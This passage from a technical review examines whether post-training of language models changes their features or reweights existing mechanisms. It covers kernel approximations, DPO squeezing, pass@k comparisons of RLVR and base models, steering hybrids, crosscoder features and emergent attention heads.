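The fixed kernel matched fine-tuning much more closely when the task used a prompt. For film reviews, the prompt added "It was ___." after the review, and the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" were compared. With 16 examples per label on the SST-2 sentiment task, a classifier built from the kernel scored 88.3%, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. With a new classification layer instead of a prompt, the kernel scored 62.3% and fine-tuning 79.7%.

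Their theory's explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into a case of what the model learned in pretraining. They assume that an infinitely wide pretrained model would then solve the task without fine-tuning. As the model gets wider, the error before fine-tuning shrinks, so fine-tuning has less to correct and barely changes the features. A new classification layer breaks this assumption because its starting error doesn't vanish as width grows.

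If a kernel classifier does well, the starting features are good enough for the task, but real training might still have changed them. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the fine-tuned weights into the linear approximation and measured its accuracy. These are some of their results with Adam and 64 examples per label. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linear approximation | Fine-tuned model | Share of the gain recovered |
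|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| MR (film reviews) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI (the same, for image captions) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

The kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning looked lazy on eight. The thresholds were generous. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the gain, and the features counted as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2.0, so they would count as fixed even if every entry had doubled.

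Poor prompts may explain some of the failures. The prompt for TREC, which asks what kind of answer a question needs, was little more than a colon, and the kernel scored 56.0% against 80.3% for fine-tuning. But prompts and starting accuracy don't explain all the failures. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the model was well above chance before fine-tuning, but did well on RTE, another sentence-pair task, where the model started near chance.

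These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The largest used 512 examples per label with one-word answers, a tiny dataset compared with the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think.

### Adapters and pulling the weights back

Low-rank adapters complicate the question because they train a product of two matrices. Malladi and colleagues proved that if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent is lazy, an adapter of high enough rank has nearly the same kernel. The proof treats the initially random matrix as a fixed projection of the gradients, which is reasonable only while that matrix barely moves. The rank-1 adapter whose direction turns, from the discussion of emergent misalignment, is outside this regime because its two vectors strengthen each other.

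Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make adapter training lazy on purpose. They added a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting point $\theta_0$:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Their upper bound on the distance from $\theta_0$ grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. They also bound the gap between the real model and a linear model trained alongside it, and that bound keeps growing with time even when the penalty is strong. The true gap may be far below the bound, so the model may stay in the lazy regime during long training, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

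On SST-2, again with RoBERTa-base, a penalty of $\mu=10$ reduced the distance from 2.52 to 0.34, and accuracy barely changed (91.2% against 91.6%). Although the update was about seven times smaller, the divergence between the real model's predictions and the linear model's fell by only about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to whether training was lazy.

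### Kernels in large models

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two models of current size, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while training adapters on a financial sentiment task. The kernel changed in size but hardly in direction, and its cosine with the original kernel stayed above 0.99. They proved that when the direction changes this little, training resembles training with the original kernel at a varying speed, plus an error term. At a cosine of 0.99, that term can be up to about 14% of the largest update the kernel allows.

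There can be a good deal of feature learning in the strong sense even with a cosine that high. Suppose there are 100 examples, half with each label, and the kernel has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Fine-tuning then adds 0.1 to the entry for every pair with the same label, including the diagonal, and subtracts 0.1 for every pair with different labels. The cosine with the original kernel is 0.995, but the model now learns the mode that separates the two labels 11 times faster, and alignment with the task has risen from 0.01 to 0.11.

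The cosine stays high because a component shared by all the examples dominates the kernel. Removing that component first would lower the cosine to 0.74, so researchers who want to detect task-specific change should centre the kernel or measure alignment directly.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* compares released models with their linear approximations and reports the KL divergence between the two, which is zero if they give every next token the same probability. The table also shows the share of weights that training did not change.

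| Starting model | Training | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on R1's reasoning traces | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| The resulting 1.5B model | GRPO on mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| The same | GRPO on code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on mathematics and code | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |

For both SFT models, the linear approximation is worse than guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens, which would give a divergence of at most 11.9. The 8B SFT model kept more of its weights unchanged than either of the 1.5B GRPO models, yet its linear approximation was far worse. This is another case where the amount of weight change is a poor guide to linearity.

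The low values for GRPO are harder to interpret. If GRPO changes the probabilities of most tokens only slightly, the starting model would also closely match the trained one, and the linear approximation would have little to predict. The measure Malladi and colleagues used, the share of the gain recovered, avoids this problem.

Two other measurements in the same study support the contrast. The leading directions of the activations rotated much less under reinforcement learning than under SFT, and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the entries of the empirical NTK changed only marginally under reinforcement learning but substantially under SFT. Ordinary RLVR seems to stay close to the lazy regime. But the released models also differ in their data and length of training, so the contrast may not be due to the objective. SFT can stay close to the lazy regime or leave it, since a short adapter run kept the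 kernel's direction nearly fixed while long SFT on reasoning traces took models far outside their linear approximations.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, give reasons to think that the regime can differ from feature to feature within a single training run. They analysed diagonal linear networks, in which each input dimension has its own first-layer and second-layer weights, and the product of the two determines how much the output depends on that dimension. They trained a network on one task, reset the second layer to a chosen scale, and then trained it on another task.

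When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many solutions fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues derived which one fine-tuning reaches, and described it by two properties. One is whether training favours solutions that use only a few dimensions, which in these networks is a mark of feature learning. The other is whether it favours dimensions that pretraining had already used. The possible combinations form four regimes:

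- A lazy regime that depends on pretraining, where the network reuses its old features with little change.
- A feature-learning regime that ignores pretraining and picks out a few dimensions afresh.
- A lazy regime that ignores pretraining, so that pretraining brings no benefit.
- An intermediate regime, where the network selects some of its pretrained features and refines them.

They also proved a trade-off between the two properties, so no network can have both in full. The regime depends partly on the scale of the weights before pretraining. Initial weights that are small in the first layer relative to the second push fine-tuning towards feature learning.

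This prediction held up in experiments with a ResNet, a standard network for classifying images. The network was pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others, and this was repeated for fifty random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning. The final layer's activations also used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning but stayed within those they had used before, as predicted for the intermediate regime.

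The theory describes where fine-tuning ends, but a simplified version also shows the path. Take one dimension, with a first-layer weight $w_0$ left over from pretraining and a second-layer weight reset to zero. Its strength $a$ then obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{w_0^4+4a^2}\,(s-a).$$

If $w_0$ is large, the square root stays close to $w_0^2$ and the dimension behaves like a kernel mode. If $w_0$ is tiny, the square root is almost $2a$ and the dimension has a plateau. With $s=1$, a feature that pretraining left at $w_0^2=1$ reaches half strength at $t=0.6$. It learns fastest at the start, even though its kernel more than doubles by the end. A feature with $w_0^2=0.0001$ reaches half strength only at $t=5.3$.

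Both kinds of feature can exist in the same network. A single fine-tuning run could therefore adjust old features immediately and build new ones after a delay, so labeling the whole run "lazy" might miss a few features that form late. This may not apply to language models, because post-training normally keeps the pretrained output layer instead of resetting it.

### One step at a time

The equation for $\Delta f$ holds for any small step, whether or not training is lazy, as long as the kernel is the one at the current weights. Researchers can recompute this empirical NTK as training proceeds and use it to work out how an update on one example affects another, without assuming that the kernel stays fixed.

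Ren and Sutherland (2025) applied this approach to SFT, where the kernel acts as the model's measure of similarity between examples. Training on one response also raises the probability of others that are similar under the kernel, including unintended ones. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) builds on their work and credits them with identifying a squeezing effect in DPO when the training pairs are off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not generate the responses.

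To see how squeezing works, suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the last one belongs to a rejected response. A gradient step lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1 on the scores, the probabilities are 79.9%, 13.9%, 6.2% and 0.02%. The most likely token has become more likely and the middle two less likely, although the training pair need not have included any of the three.

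A preferred response that began with one of the middle tokens could also become less likely, unless the upward push on it was strong enough. The DPO loss would not prevent this, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses and keeps falling as long as the rejected one loses more. By contrast, pushing down the most likely token lowers its probability from 70% to 59% and raises all the others. This helps explain why on-policy pairs, whose rejected responses the model is reasonably likely to write, have an advantage.

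Squeezing also speeds up, because the gap between the top token and the others grows faster as it widens. So a model's outputs could become concentrated quite quickly during DPO with no change in its features. Olmo 3's preference pairs were off-policy in this sense, since other models wrote both responses in each pair.

Tomihari extended the step-by-step analysis to reinforcement learning. Let $\phi$ be the final activation vector for one context, $\phi'$ the vector for another, and $W$ the output layer, which turns these vectors into token scores. The kernel then has two parts,

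$$K = (\phi\cdot\phi')\,I + W\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\theta}\Big(\frac{\partial\phi'}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}W^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\theta$ here stands for the weights below the output layer. The first part comes from changes to the output layer, and the second from changes to the activations.

The first part distinguishes poorly between contexts, because activation vectors from different contexts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the vectors of two contexts have a positive dot product, rewarding a token in one context raises it more than any other token in the second context too, whether or not it fits there. Since the model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, Tomihari argues that this makes the model more confident and its answers less varied.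 In GRPO training of Pythia-2.8B, with a reward model scoring the answers, the entropy of the first token fell steadily.

Early in the same run, the output layer had covered a larger share of its final distance than any other group of weights. Each share is relative to that group's own final distance, so the output layer may not have moved furthest, and the other layers were moving at the same time. Lazy training could also produce this difference in speed, which falls well short of a developmental stage.

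Tomihari then trained the output layer alone before training the whole model. With the activations frozen, the model is exactly linear in the weights being trained, but this first phase improved the reward very little. Most of the gain came once training included the other layers, when the reward at first rose faster than in ordinary training. Changing only how the output layer scores fixed activations was evidently not enough. This doesn't rule out the lazy regime, because a linear approximation in all the weights still allows the activations to shift slightly.

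### Conditions that favour each regime

Whether fine-tuning changes a model's features depends partly on the format of the task. A prompt that resembles pretraining text favours lazy training, in which the features barely change, and an unfamiliar output format favours feature learning. SFT should therefore change a base model's features more when the chat format is new to it, and later post-training steps should change them less. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the format from the effects of the data and the length of training.

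The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning is lazy. On AG News, which involves sorting news articles by topic, Malladi and colleagues' kernel classifier did well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy. They suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough for the task, but the rate that scored best was larger and took the model out of the lazy regime. SFT often uses much higher learning rates than reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the difference between them.

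Distance from pretraining and length of training are best considered together. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* includes a small experiment that controls both. The researchers pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it with GRPO. When the uncommon digits had been rarer in pretraining, the starting kernel aligned with them less and the network needed more steps to learn them.

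They found something similar in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training on the hardest solvable MATH problems for 512 steps brought little improvement on those problems, though pass@128 on OlympiadBench rose from 68.8% to 69.9%. When they extended training to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. Overall pass@128 fell because the model was forgetting easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved.

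Long training on hard problems is therefore the most promising place to look for feature learning in RLVR. The paper connects this with a theory that explains grokking as a switch from lazy training to feature learning. Such a switch would be a good candidate for a developmental stage, but the evidence doesn't yet show one. The gains on unsolved problems were steady, and a breakdown of the linear approximation is not enough to establish whether the kernel became better aligned with the task.

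The sudden climbs on DELTA's programming puzzles would be a better test. Researchers could compare the log-odds with the GRPO equation, as suggested earlier, and also measure the kernel's alignment with correct programs during the plateau. If alignment rose before the climb and the log-odds then rose faster than the equation predicts, the climb would be hard to explain without feature learning. If alignment stayed flat and the log-odds followed the equation, lazy training would be enough to explain the climb.

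## Whether post-training builds new mechanisms or reweights old ones

Fine-tuning can change a model's features by building a new mechanism or by strengthening an old one, and measurements of the kernel don't distinguish between the two. The formation of the induction circuit is the clearest example of a stage in pretraining because the model had no such mechanism before. If post-training instead only reweights existing mechanisms, its sudden changes are more likely to be S-curves than phase transitions in the strict sense.

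### What would count as evidence

Researchers can copy activations from the tuned model into the base model. If the base model's later layers then produce the tuned behaviour, those layers already had what they needed. Similarly, if steering the base model makes it behave like the tuned model, the base model could already turn the steering direction into that behaviour. Either result would favour reweighting. Evidence for a new mechanism would be a feature of the tuned model with no counterpart in the base model, or success on problems that the base model never solves.

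Success on new problems is weaker evidence that post-training built a new mechanism than it seems. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 38,000 attempts. If training makes each step 99.9% reliable, the model succeeds about 90% of the time, even though it still uses the same mechanisms as before.

The circuit studies of 2024 mostly favoured reweighting. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on procedurally defined tasks and described the result as a thin wrapper around existing capabilities. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning enhanced a circuit the base model already had for entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds which object. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left the vectors that promote toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts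 in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) caution that much of the earlier work was limited to a single circuit or a toy model, and that conclusive evidence is still missing.

### Steering with a base model's own directions

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, giving both models the same reasoning traces. In each model, they took the average layer 10 activation from usually 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average.

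The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model made it backtrack about as much as adding the tuned model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not simply raise the probability of "wait", and directions for other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect.

Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use. If so, fine-tuning did more than reweight old mechanisms, because it connected the representation to backtracking. However, the connection may have existed in the base model and been too weak to notice. For example, if the log-odds of backtracking were −12 in the base model and −4 in the tuned model, and steering with the direction added 4 to both, the probability would rise from 2% to 50% in the tuned model but only to 0.03%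 in the base model. The researchers counted words such as "wait" in the output, which would not detect so small a change. They could detect it by measuring the log-probability of those words in the steered base model.

The direction is also only part of the mechanism, because it was active in much of the tuned model's text, including places where no backtracking followed. The study covers one model.

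### Base models that reason with help

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reconstruct whole reasoning models from their base models. They worked with nine pairs, each a base model and a "thinking" model made from it:

1. They averaged the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and fitted a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features. Each feature stands for a kind of reasoning step.
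2. They had the base model read the thinking model's text and found the places where it would have chosen a different next token. For each kind of step, they trained one direction that pushes the base model towards the thinking model's choice. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
3. They combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the answer, but wherever the models disagree about the next token, the thinking model's activations select a kind of step and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model.

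On three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and thinking model when the thinking model came from reinforcement learning alone. When it came from SFT on R1's reasoning, they recovered about 11%. (A plain average of the published SFT figures is nearer 8%.) These are some of the results on MATH-500:

| Base model | Training of the thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
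|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

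Even with reinforcement learning, the hybrids for the two larger models closed only about half of the gap on competition problems. New mechanisms may account for the rest, though a better way of steering might also close it.

Steering may create the ability it is supposed to reveal. The researchers trained the directions to reproduce the tuned model's choices, so adding them is itself a small form of fine-tuning. The controls partly address this concern. In the two pairs tested, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but only 20–28% when it applied a randomly chosen kind of step. With random directions of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model. A handful of fixed directions also can't do arithmetic, so while they can prompt the base model to check a sum, the base model has to carry out the check. The result is therefore good evidence that the base model has most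 of the required abilities, but not that it would ever use them together unaided.

The contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT is harder to interpret, because SFT had changed the models more. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrid had to steer about 23% of tokens for the SFT model and 12% for the reinforcement learning model. As in Cai and colleagues' rank-1 test, a few directions will reproduce a small change better than a large one, whatever the change consists of. Venhoff and colleagues accept that the low recovery for SFT might reflect the limits of their method. Repeating the test on an SFT run stopped before it had changed the model more than reinforcement learning does would help to show whether the size of the change explains the low recovery.

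### Whether learning "when" is a new mechanism

In these hybrids, the thinking model determines when to steer the base model and towards what. Venhoff and colleagues describe this as a heuristic for using mechanisms the base model already has. But a model has to compute when to backtrack, and that computation could be new.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, isolated this kind of learning in an arithmetic task with 11 relabelled numbers, where they controlled which strategies the model knew. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

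In one experiment, three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were trained with SFT on forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or a random mixture of both. Each then solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations. After that, all three were trained with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The mixed model quickly passed 95% with all three seeds because it learned to match the strategy to the problem.

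The researchers assigned strategies at random in the SFT data, so the model could not have learned from it to match strategies to problem types. Reinforcement learning therefore created, or greatly strengthened, a link between problem type and choice of strategy, rather than only making one strategy more common. The link may be very simple, because the wording of each problem makes its type obvious, but it is closer to a small new connection than to plain reweighting.

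No new strategy appeared in any run. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the runs were short, trained only a low-rank adapter and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Still, the experiment shows that reward can rise quickly when a model only learns to choose between strategies it already has.

### What the base model can already solve

The best-known argument for reweighting looks only at outputs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their starting models using pass@k. If a model gives $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are right, the standard estimate is

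$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ answers that contain no right answer. If two of 10 answers are right, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right answer, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

With one sample per problem ($k=1$), the RLVR models did better than their base models. The base models caught up and then overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR counterpart by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RLVR model could. A model distilled from R1 outperformed its base model at every $k$ tested, so Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation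 can add new reasoning patterns but current RLVR does not.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for five of six in AIME 2024. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guessed program would hardly ever pass all the tests.

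Another objection is that "already able" means little if $k$ can be arbitrarily large. Yue and colleagues grant that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, but point out that drawing 128 or 1,024 samples is feasible. For the question of stages, a better choice of $k$ is the number of attempts the model makes at each problem during training, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem until an attempt succeeds. If a run samples 16 answers to each problem and goes through the problems ten times, a solution that the model finds in 0.1% of attempts has a 15% chance of appearing at least once, or more if progress on related problems raises the success rate.

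A falling pass@k doesn't prove that a model has lost a mechanism. If the success rate on a problem drops from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. The model would still produce the solution, but a tenth as often. Pass@k measures which problems a model solves, not how it solves them. DELTA's puzzles, which a model failed in all 128 attempts and solved after training, are an exception to the pattern in Yue and colleagues' results, but they don't show whether training built a new mechanism or reweighted old ones.

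Venhoff and colleagues cite work that found reinforcement learning mainly amplifies patterns from pretraining. That work trained models from scratch on known mixtures of open data, so it provides better evidence than studies of models whose pretraining data is unknown. Reinforcement learning made one style of output dominant, and which style depended on the model's size.

### A few decisive tokens

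Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how likely the base model was to write the RLVR model's solutions, and found them about as predictable as the base model's more typical answers. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely choices. Suppose the base model would almost certainly write all but ten of a solution's 1,000 tokens, and gives each of the other ten a probability of 1%. Those ten raise the perplexity by less than 5%, but the base model has only a one in $10^{20}$ chance of writing all of them.

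*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, token by token, with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning, one with the SimpleRL recipe and one with DAPO, which restrains the updates less. In the trained models' own answers, the next-token probabilities nearly matched the base model's at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO.

They then tested whether the remaining positions matter. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token at positions where the two differed substantially. In another, they swapped the roles. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and the average number of tokens that actually changed:

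| Main writer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

So a small share of the tokens accounts for nearly all of the gain. Most of the new choices were already plausible under the base model. At positions where the models differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. For DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

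This fits reweighting well at the level of single tokens, but it doesn't show how the trained model picks the right token at the right time. The substituted tokens come from a complete trained model that has read everything written so far. Even a new mechanism for planning could affect the output by choosing among plausible words. Meng and colleagues note that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter. If 5% of the 280 DAPO substitutions in each answer were of this kind, there would be about 14, and the base model would hardly ever make all 14 choices on its own.

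In checkpoints from a DAPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, divergence from the base model increased throughout training, and it increased fastest at the positions that already differed most. The set of strongly changed positions became more like the final set, gradually at first and then sharply near the end. This sharp rise in similarity is weak evidence of a transition, because the set must match the final one as the run ends, and because which positions count as strongly changed depends on a threshold.

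### Attention heads that emerge

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue more directly that post-training builds new structure. They looked for circuits, the parts of a network that account for a particular output, by estimating how much each connection between components contributes to that output and keeping the highest-scoring connections. They call an attention head "emergent" if it belongs to the tuned model's circuit but not to the base model's.

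Park, Jeong and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same set of mathematics problems with SFT and with GRPO, and extracted a circuit every 100 steps. SFT added many attention heads to the circuit, about half of them by step 100, and most remained until the end. GRPO added fewer, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. They interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and then drops those that don't help.

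Training doesn't add heads to the network. An "emergent" head is one that enters the circuit, which can happen because its score moves from just below the cut-off to just above it. The heads that appear and disappear under GRPO may also be ones that stay close to the cut-off. Some heads from GRPO circuits probably had a function before training. When the researchers halved the output of a group of them in the base model, its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 3.3, while its MATH score rose from 56 to 63.

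The circuits may also explain different behaviors, because the target output was an opening such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning models and one such as "To determine" for the base models. Some of the new heads may therefore contribute to the style of the opening rather than to the reasoning that follows.

Removing emergent heads gave mixed results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, removing a few of them lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 40.0 to 53.3. Removing about ten heads from Park, Jeong and Kang's own SFT model was much more harmful, often bringing scores close to zero. But removing heads associated with trivia questions also brought the small distilled model's score to zero, so a collapse in score doesn't show that a head is part of a reasoning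 mechanism. Olsson and colleagues could describe what an induction head does and predict where it would attend. Nobody has yet done this for the heads that emerge in post-training. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mostly optimises existing pathways.

### Features with no counterpart in the base model

When researchers train a crosscoder on a base model and its tuned version, a feature looks new if its vector for the base model has shrunk to zero. Minder and colleagues showed that the usual training loss can shrink this vector to zero even for features that both models have.

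The penalty on long vectors can remove weak ones. Suppose a feature is active with strength $m$ in a model, and training sets the length $d$ of its crosscoder vector to minimise $(m-d)^2 + 0.4\,d$. The best length is $m-0.2$, or zero if $m$ is smaller than 0.2. A feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets a vector of length 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so a fivefold reweighting looks like a new feature. The loss can also split a shared concept, so that one feature represents it in the chat model and a combination of others represents it in the base model.

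To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues asked how well a supposedly new feature $j$ explains the base model's activations. They found the multiple of its chat vector that fits them best,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

and divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. Here $f_j(x_i)$ is the feature's strength on text $x_i$, $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ its vector in the chat model and $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ the base model's activation. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. They applied the idea separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and to what it missed, which distinguishes the two errors.

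In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the usual crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed this test. A different kind of crosscoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features active instead of penalising length, and most of the features it labelled chat-only were in fact specific to the chat model. One of these responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user or to various reasons for refusing a request.

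Minder and colleagues also added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They measured how far the predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones over the first nine response tokens they analysed. Of the 3,176 features that this second crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model, adding the top half reduced the difference by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. The most chat-specific features therefore matter for chat behaviour, at least at the start of a response. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as its features did.

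This is some of the best evidence that chat training leaves something new in the activations, but it doesn't show that training built a new mechanism. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The base model may have made little use of those tokens, so the features could be old concepts that became active on them. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish this from a truly new feature.

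### Features under SFT and reinforcement learning

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare SFT and GRPO on the same mathematics problems, starting from the same base models. SFT produced many features found almost only in the tuned model, while GRPO produced few. However, the runs differed in more than the training method, because SFT imitated a stronger model's solutions and used a learning rate 50 times higher. The crosscoder loss also penalised vector length, so some of the apparently new features may be artefacts of the kind Minder and colleagues found.

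They also followed the 50 most distinctive features through training. Under SFT, many features stayed in the top 50 throughout, but under GRPO the list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next and settled only towards the end. This resembles the behaviour of the attention heads in *Thinking Sparks!* and could indicate continuing reorganisation. But if GRPO makes only a few features distinctive, most of the top 50 barely differ between the models, and small errors would reshuffle the list. The researchers also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, which is another source of apparent turnover.

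To find features behind the gains from GRPO, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They kept the features whose activity rose most on these questions across five tasks, which left 50 features in one model and 16 in the other. Removing these features from the GRPO models made them fail 14–46% of the selected questions. Amplifying the features in the base models made those models answer 13–56% correctly. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the base models already had the knowledge.

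Both results look stronger than they are because the questions were selected to be ones the base model gets wrong. Any change to its answers can therefore only raise its score. On a question with four options, a model that switches at random to one of the other three is right a third of the time. Qwen3-4B's gains were between 21% and 38%, which is not clearly better than random switching. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 56% on SciQ, a science test, is harder to explain this way. A much better test would amplify randomly chosen features and include questions that the base model already gets right.

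### When a combination is a new mechanism

Reinforcement learning may combine old skills even if it adds no new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in their title that models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones". Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead count composition as an improvement of existing strategies.

Whether models learn to combine skills appears to depend on what they practise. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but that models rarely solved problems combining two of them. A model that could chain two such skills freely should solve nearly half of those problems, so the models lacked something besides the skills themselves. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on combined tasks improves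 the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Training on combined problems can improve accuracy on longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next, and tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. The model may have learned a general way to chain problems, or it may have become more reliable on each part. If a chain succeeds only when all three parts do, raising the reliability of each part from 74% to 89% would produce the same gain. Comparing accuracy on chains with the product of the accuracies on their parts would help distinguish these explanations.

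Induction heads are themselves a combination, since one head uses the output of an earlier head. They count as a new mechanism because the connected heads do something that neither does alone. By the same standard, a combination learned in post-training is a new mechanism if removing some internal connection destroys the combined ability but leaves the separate skills intact. No study of composition described here has run that test.

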